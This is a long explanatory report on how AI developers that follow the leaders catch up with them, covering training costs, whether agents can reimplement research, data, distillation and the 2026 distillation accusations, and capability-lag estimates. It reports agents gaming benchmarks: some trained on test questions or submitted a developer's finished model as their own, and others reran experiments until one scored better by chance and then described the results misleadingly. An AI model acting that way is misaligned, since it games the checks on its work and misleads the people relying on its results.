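For example, an H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At a quarter of that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of peak speed, and DeepSeek's published hours for V3 imply about 33%.

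The last two columns below follow from their results.

| Developer | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Other spending per $1 of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

If final runs made up a similar share of DeepSeek's research compute spending, the $5.87 million it spent on them for V3 and R1 would imply a total of $26 million to $61 million. Nobody outside the company knows whether the share was similar.

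A follower that knew exactly what to do could, in principle, copy a leader's model for about a tenth of the price, because it would pay only for the final run. Denain and Wu raise this possibility and look for signs of it. If followers learn from leaders, they should spend less on experiments and more of their budget on final runs.

MiniMax fits this prediction, and Z.ai mostly doesn't. For each dollar spent on final training runs, MiniMax spent 64% less than OpenAI on everything else, while Z.ai spent 24% less. But about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's. Excluding them overcorrects, because it removes the cost of training the video models but keeps the cost of the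 research behind them. Denain and Wu conclude that three data points with such wide margins of error aren't enough to confirm or reject the prediction.

A follower also couldn't avoid all of the other spending, because part of it pays for synthetic training data. Some of the research is for future models. The figures are in dollars, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for how busy the chips are during reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive and raise their share of spending.

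A low ratio could also mean that a follower couldn't afford some experiments and built a worse model as a result. The ratio alone can't distinguish this from successful copying. Either way, published research and rumours did not save these two followers most of the cost of building a competitive model.

### Can AI agents do the reimplementation?

Much of that surrounding work is reading papers, writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. If AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) could do it, a follower would need fewer skilled people.

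*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested whether agents can post-train a small model. Each agent got a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark, using any data and method it chose. The test covered all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks, and compared the results with the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained.

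These are the average results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the study:

| Test | Base model | Base model with examples | After the agent's training | Developer's version | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
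| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

The agent raised the study's weighted average score from 7.5%, for base models given no examples, to 23.2%. The developers' versions scored 51.1%, so the agent recovered 36% of the gap. But base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format. When the researchers showed them a few worked examples, the average rose to 18.1% without further training. Measured from that baseline, the agent recovered only 15% of the gap. On four of the seven tests, the model it trained did no better than a base model given examples. The science result is also weaker than it looks, since random guessing scores 25%.

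Agents did beat the developers in a few narrow cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the tool-use test, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, and the agent only had to improve the score on one test. The agents' runs were also cheap. For Opus 4.6, all 28 combinations together cost at most about $1,600 in chip time and model fees, or less than $60 each on average, whereas a developer's post-training can take thousands of chip-hours.

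In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a Gemma model to write programs. Its first attempt used about 203,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training, added a missing configuration file and trained the model once more. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, and the run used $4.62 in model fees.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading the developer's finished model and submitting it as their own. Rank and colleagues gave such runs the base model's score. A real follower would have no reason to avoid using the finished model if the licence allowed it, which is another reason published weights are more useful than published methods.

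The PostTrainBench scores date from March 2026, when agents were already improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had scored only 9.9%. By August, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) had analysed 1,338 such attempts. It found that leading agents reliably completed the whole process and, on average, beat the base model on all seven benchmarks. In one run, Claude Code raised a model's score on school arithmetic from 10% to 65% within four hours. The study concludes that carrying out a chosen strategy is no longer the agents' main limitation.

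Agents still struggle with harder material. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) gave them up to 24 hours to improve models that handle sound, images and video. Just over half of the 48 average results were worse than the untouched base model, and the largest average gain was 0.73 percentage points. Agents often made a model worse by continuing to experiment, and the version they submitted scored up to 5.4 points below the best one they had tested.

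Agents do much better when researchers have released working code. For *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked people to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 papers with public code, all from a leading machine-learning conference. People got results compatible with the published figure in 70% of cases. In 12.5%, the experiment ran but gave a different number, and in another 12.7%, missing files or broken code stopped it. Four agents then attempted the 1,029 results that people had confirmed and reproduced 76.4% of them on average.

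The researchers also had an agent repair each paper's code, write setup instructions, and record every choice the paper had left open. This raised the success rate to 92.6% and shrank the gap between the best and worst agents from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9. Good documentation therefore made up for most of the difference in the agents' ability. But about 39% of the tasks required only evaluating a model, not training one, and the researchers left out papers that needed too much compute. An agent could use at most eight H100s, far fewer than the 992 chips Meta had to keep running for OPT.

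Another approach is to train a model specifically to replicate research. Inherent Laboratories built Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a much larger coding model from OpenAI. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that the pair clearly outperforms the larger model alone on tasks from 100 papers, which suggests that choosing what to try is a separate skill from writing the code.

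Agents struggle more when they have to develop the method themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article based on two case studies, argues that agents make progress mainly where success is easy to check. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this by giving Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a method as good as SDPO, a recent post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times.

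Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and described the results misleadingly. A developer using such agents to reproduce a rival's model would have to pay someone to check their work.

The follow-up tests most resemble a follower's situation. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the full text, but none of them matched the published result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several bad results. A human team can make the same mistake, since a bad first result may be due to faulty code rather than a method that doesn't work.

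## How much depends on data, including the rival model's own outputs?

A team that gets a rival's training method working still needs data to train on, and developers share much less of their data than of their methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, faced this problem when it built its first fully open language model. According to *OLMo* (2024), even developers who publish a model's weights often withhold the training text or describe it too briefly for anyone to rebuild it.

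In Patel and Han's experiments, the 2025 recipe saved 3.7× in compute on its own and about 15× when combined with text from the same year. This suggests that a follower with the 2025 recipe but only the 2019 text would need about four times as much compute as a follower with both. Anyone can download the 2025 text, but followers lack the data that leaders have never released, and outsiders can't test how much that data helps.

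### One design, two sets of data

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models come close to a test of data alone, because they keep most of the design and settings of their predecessor, OLMo 2, but are trained on different text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, in *Olmo 3*, along with the code, training logs and data for every stage.

The institute trained both models in stages. The first stage uses trillions of tokens of general text, such as web pages, academic papers and code. The second, called midtraining, uses a much smaller mix with many maths problems, programming tasks and question-and-answer pairs. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter versions:

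| Model and stage | Tokens so far | Maths | Programming | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, general text | 4 trillion | 12.7 | 7.1 | 68.6 |
| OLMo 2, after midtraining | 4.15 trillion | 41.7 | 10.4 | 72.4 |
| Olmo 3, general text | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 19.8 | 68.5 |
| Olmo 3, after midtraining | 6 trillion | 59.8 | 31.9 | 71.3 |

Midtraining used less than 2% of Olmo 3's tokens and more than doubled its maths score, although the score fell back to 54.4 after the team trained it on long documents. Olmo 3's programming score was triple its predecessor's, while its score for general questions was about the same. Ettinger and colleagues credit the gains largely to the extra science, maths and code in the training text, but Olmo 3 also trained on about 45% more tokens, which may explain some of the improvement.

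The institute had seen the same effect before. *Dolma* (2024) reports significantly better results from a newer release of its text collection, with the model held constant, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) attributes large gains to the first version of the midtraining mix.

Choosing the training text takes many experiments. For Olmo 3, the team removed duplicates across trillions of tokens, converted academic PDFs into plain text, and repeated the best documents more often than the rest. It compared possible mixes by training small models with up to 1 billion parameters. Another developer can skip this work by downloading the finished mix, but has to repeat it if it has only read about the steps.

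Some text is also expensive to use. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a dispute over some 500,000 books, or about $3,000 per book. If a book has about 100,000 tokens, the settlement covers 50 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text in Olmo 3's first stage. This shows that text can cost far more than the chips that process it, although a settlement over past copying is not a market price.

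### Why Olmo 3's sixfold saving is an upper bound

The institute's best reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, performs nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Both have about 32 billion parameters, so by the formula C = 6ND, Olmo also took about a sixth of the pre-training compute. The original Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Version 3.1 took another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which would add about $0.2 million at the same rate. These figures exclude the team's research to develop the training recipe, which used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

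Olmo 3's training data includes chains of reasoning that other models generated, so part of the saving comes from distillation. Anson Ho of Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because better filtering and the midtraining mix also contributed.

A second reason to treat it as an upper bound is that Olmo did not fully match Qwen. In the institute's own tests, Qwen scored higher on nine of 16 benchmarks, including GPQA, a graduate-level science test, where it got 67.3 to Olmo's 57.5. Olmo would have needed more compute or better data to catch up on those nine. Ho's essay describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size, but Ettinger and colleagues write only of "narrowing the gap".

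The bound applies to this one project. A follower with a stronger teacher, or with more of its outputs, might save more.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. The developer gives the model an environment, which consists of a task, a place to attempt it, and an automatic check of the result. In a bug-fixing environment, for example, the model receives a faulty program and a description of the fault, and earns a reward if its corrected version passes a set of tests.

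Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list the tasks that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model:

| Type of task | Number | How DeepSeek scored the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 26,000 | Compared the final answer with a known one |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Ran the program on hidden test cases |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Ran the tests that came with the code |
| Science questions | 22,000 | Checked the chosen option |
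| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Checked the answer automatically |
| General requests | 66,000 | Used models trained to judge responses |

The DeepSeek-R1 paper concludes that the key to reasoning training is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, not large-scale human annotation. DeepSeek did not release the questions, so a developer following the paper would have to find about 26,000 maths problems itself.

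A developer also has to build the checkers that grade a model's answers. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest websites that do not publish their test cases. It had one of its older models write programs that generate test inputs, then threw out any test that a known correct solution failed and kept those that exposed wrong solutions. Another team could repeat this from the published description, but it would need its own archive of right and wrong solutions.

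Some skills are harder to check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to tell whether they were correct. Tests of larger software projects ran so slowly that the company did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. Writing has to be graded by a model, and with enough training, the model being trained learns to exploit flaws in the grading. DeepSeek therefore used human-made examples to train for tasks like these and kept the reinforcement learning short.

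Even for reasoning, DeepSeek needed some human work. Annotators rewrote samples of the model's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model imitated those samples to rewrite many more, and people checked the results. If experts charged $100 an hour and took an hour per example, writing all of R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples by hand would have cost $80 million.

A follower can get some environments for free. The Allen Institute released its reinforcement learning tasks for maths, programming, following instructions and general chat. Startups also build environments for AI developers, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists interviews with people in that business. Prices are mostly private, so outsiders can't say what a leader's full collection would cost to replace.

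Secret training data also makes reproductions harder to judge. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which meaningless rewards improved a model's scores as much as correct ones, because the test questions were already in the base model's training data. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, the two open projects that matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment, both started from Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba has not published that model's training data, so some of their apparent gain could come from memorized test questions.

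### How distillation works

A follower can avoid much of this work by having a stronger model write the training data. Distillation originally meant training a student model to produce probabilities similar to a teacher model's. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and everything else 2%. The student learns more from these probabilities than it would from the single word "Canberra".

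A rival normally sees only the finished text. Followers therefore use a simpler procedure, which most people now also call distillation:

1. The follower collects questions or tasks that cover the skills it wants.
2. The teacher answers each one, if possible with its reasoning written out.
3. The follower removes bad answers, for instance by checking the final result or running the code.
4. It fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

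DeepSeek used its own models' outputs as training data. It gathered about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling several answers to each question and keeping only the correct ones, then added about 200,000 non-reasoning examples. It used the combined set to train R1 and to fine-tune smaller open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

Ho estimates the whole set at about 4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, generating that much with a teacher model would cost $40,000, compared with $80 million for the imagined experts. The training takes little compute, because one pass through DeepSeek's examples adds only about 0.02% to the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba had already used to pre-train Qwen2.5.

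### What R1's students learned

The largest students came fairly close to R1 on the tests that DeepSeek reported, and the smallest did not.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
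| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How well distillation seems to work depends heavily on the benchmark. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but got only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would get about 25%. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. He distrusts both numbers as guides to general ability, because estimates for a broad skill should not differ so much between benchmarks.

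The Allen Institute's tests provide a more direct check because they cover both the 32-billion-parameter student and Alibaba's own post-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, which share a base model.

| Test | Alibaba's version | Trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 15.7 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
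| PopQA (recalling facts) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The student improved greatly at maths and programming, learned no new facts, and became much worse at following instructions and at chat. R1 scored 87.6 on the chat test in DeepSeek's paper, so the student did not learn all of its teacher's skills. DeepSeek was trying to transfer reasoning and might have kept the other skills with more varied examples. Still, someone who saw only the first three rows would think the student had nearly caught up with R1.

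OpenAI's "mini" models are a better guide to broad ability, because the company sells them as general assistants. Judging by their speed, Ho thinks they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of skills.

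A follower also still needs reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, argues that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well in many different environments. Imitation mostly shows the student model examples of successful attempts. On a task with hundreds of steps, the student will make mistakes the teacher never made, so the examples don't show it how to recover. Reinforcement learning lets it practise on those mistakes.

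The Olmo 3 team found gains at each stage of post-training, including the reinforcement learning that followed training on other models' reasoning. For a small model, though, distillation can achieve more than reinforcement learning alone. On AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored more than 20 points higher than one trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, from the same base model. A follower would sensibly start with distillation and then continue with reinforcement learning, so it would still need the environments.

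### The accusations of 2026

Developers may distil their own models or, where the licence allows, someone else's. The dispute in 2026 was about Chinese companies using the outputs of American models without permission. Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic, which counts a request to its Claude models and the reply as one "exchange".

| Company | February disclosure | June letter | September report |
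|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million | over 151 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | no count |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | – | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | – | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu AI | – | – | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | – | – | over 400,000 |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The June letter, which Reuters saw, described Alibaba's activity as the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The last column comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and covers periods of two weeks to three months. The two Alibaba figures can't be added because their periods overlap (22 April to 5 June in the June letter, May to July in the September report).

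All of these counts come from one party. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, a US technology and national security think tank, calls the earlier figures allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic can see its own traffic better than anyone else, but it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

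The counts are also a poor measure of how much a company learned. Using Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure come to only 1.5 billion tokens. But not every exchange becomes a training example, and many may repeat one another.

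According to Anthropic, the companies collected Claude's answers to imitate and also used Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, grade their own models' work and clean training data. If so, a rival's model can supply part of each kind of data in this section, including the environments. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures that would let others check this.

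China's government dismissed the American claims, the Associated Press reported in September in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter for the state-run *Global Times* in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

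DeepSeek had already written in its R1 paper that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. Such indirect learning makes it harder to identify a model's teacher from its writing style. Ho mentions an analysis of favourite words and phrases that suggests DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google Gemini's, but he is unsure how much weight it deserves.

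Chinese sources provide better evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported the results in November in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

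These documents show, independently of Anthropic's counts, that researchers in China openly used outputs from American models. But the datasets are small, and we can't infer how a company trained its flagship model from a published experiment with 10,750 examples. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

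### How much of the catching up does distillation explain?

Ho acknowledges that he has little evidence for his guess of a several-fold saving. The evidence comes mainly from Olmo 3, OpenAI's mini models and the student models trained on R1's outputs, which show different kinds of saving. Olmo 3 saved tokens and the mini models saved parameters, and neither saving converts easily into training compute.

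American officials think the effect is larger. In a joint advisory from September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

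SCSP points out that a model's benchmark score looks the same whether its developer distilled a rival or found a better method, so scores can't settle how much depends on distillation. Denain and Wu found that spending data haven't settled it either. In Lambert's podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (September 2026), he and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI debated whether distillation explains the gap. Lambert's main takeaway from the conversation was how uncertain they both are about where AI is heading.

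The officials' view is hard to reconcile with the work followers still have to do. Distillation does not pre-train the student, and R1's students gained little or no factual knowledge. MiniMax, which has the largest count in Anthropic's February disclosure, still spent far more on other research compute than on final training runs. The several-fold estimate seems more plausible, at least for broad ability. For a narrow skill such as competition maths, the saving can be far larger.

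Even if distillation cuts the compute needed for a given capability several-fold, it would explain only part of the yearly fall in that compute, because the reduction mostly happens once. Suppose distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4, and a follower matches a leader's model a year later with a tenth of the compute. Other improvements then account for the remaining factor of 2.5. If those improvements continue at the same rate, a second follower that matches the same score a year later, also by distillation, would need only 2.5 times less compute than the first, since both had a teacher. A better teacher could reduce the compute further, but distillation would still explain much more of the first drop than of a decline that continues for years.

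## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

The usual measure of how far a follower is behind is the capability lag, the time between a leader's model reaching a benchmark score and a follower's model matching it by any means. Estimates made in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. They differ mostly because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

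### One scale for many tests

A benchmark usually stays informative for only a year or two. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, so no single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by using item response theory, a method also used in many school exams. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), explains how it works.

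Each model gets one number, its capability, and each benchmark gets two. The benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 (invented figures), a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.3, the second model would score 95%, so the benchmark would separate the two much better.

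A computer fits all these numbers together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. Nobody has to decide how much each benchmark should count, and a model can get a score without taking every test. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Other scores shift a little as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, had 144.6 points in one version of the table and 146.5 in a later one.

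### Counting back to a match

In May 2026, Epoch AI used the index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available by then. It found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better, and counted the days since.

The significance test recalculated every model's score on repeated random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

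Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first closed model with a higher score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. By score alone, Kimi was five months behind. But each model's margin of error spans about 11 points, so Kimi would probably count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which makes the lag shorter.

The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher outright. Scores differed by an average of 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

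Epoch AI's earlier analysis, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months since January 2023. The increase to four months may not mean much, because the newer average covers only five months and a few leading models.

Comparing countries gives a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The open-weight lag is shorter, probably because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024. By 2026 the top open-weight models were mostly Chinese, and the six-month figure from the stricter rule is close to the Chinese average.

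### Other tests, other lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Using benchmarks it chose itself, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

The same model looked somewhat better in British tests of hacking skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that the two models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The two reports used different tests and models, so this isn't evidence that the lag grew after July.

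Public benchmarks probably make the lag look shorter than it is. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their public scores.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Epoch AI's stricter rule is almost the same but uses a different index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed.

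Those extra 29 days show why the date of measurement matters. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so measuring on release day gives the smallest figure. Epoch AI's averages include the waiting time between releases.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models' performance shortfall fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts it at around 3% by October. These percentages can't be converted into months. If a test has a maximum score, the gap shrinks as both sides approach the maximum, even if the follower takes as long as before to reach each score.

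### Kimi K3: one model, many lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described it as the latest Chinese model to rock financial markets.

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three rivals were less than two months old, so K3 seemed to have caught up with at least the first two. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tests covered images or agentic work, and that none covered hacking, biology or long documents.

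Other ways of measuring put K3 further behind:

| Method | K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Same index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Raschka's method, from the day the weights came out | 3.1 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forecast time to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 months |

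No American model had K3's score, so scaling01 counted back to the American models with the nearest scores above and below it. On the ECI these were GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, and GPT-5.3-Codex, from February. The other approach is to fit a smooth line through each country's best models over time and measure the distance between the lines. This depends less on individual release dates, but it can hide a sudden jump.

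The choice of index makes a bigger difference. Agentic tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is strong, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The ECI also includes very hard mathematics, and on FrontierMath K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. scaling01 calculated K3's preliminary ECI score from the first available results.

The first five rows measure how long ago the leaders had K3's score. A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present score, which has to be forecast. K3's lag also depends on which model counts as the leader. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, so most comparisons leave it out. Scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, against about 155.5 for K3. If Chinese models stay on their trend line, one would reach 161 around March 2027, 11 months after the announcement,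 with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

The forecast may have been too pessimistic. Fable 5 has an ECI score of 160, about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November. If the two Anthropic models are equally capable, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview in about seven months. However, this comparison mixes two indexes, and K3 did better on Artificial Analysis's other index than on the ECI.

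Developers also have working models before they announce them, so release dates don't show when a model was first working. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true lag. But long delays are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

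### Are followers catching up faster?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras. For each era, the researchers chose benchmarks that people took seriously at the time and ran most of the tests themselves. They scaled the scores on each test so that the era's best was 100, then averaged each model's scores. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first important closed model.

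| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The time open-weight models take to catch up roughly halves from each era to the next, but this trend has only three points, and the last depends on a debatable choice. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts considered it more reliable in practice than GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of it and did better on the study's own tests. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so starting the era with that model would make the fall from the previous era about 30% instead of almost half.

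A follower that matches the first model of an era can still be behind the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4, which was 4.5 points ahead of Kimi on the ECI. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. Followers can therefore match a given model sooner and still be as many months behind the newest one as before. That would explain why Epoch AI's average open-weight lag has not halved.

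Epoch AI's main rule also produces shorter lags when leaders stop improving. Suppose a leader scores 100 in January and nobody beats that score before a follower reaches 99 in September. If one point is within the margin of error, the follower's lag is zero, because no model is significantly better that day. Counting back to the first closed model to reach the follower's score would instead give a lag of eight months.

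Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

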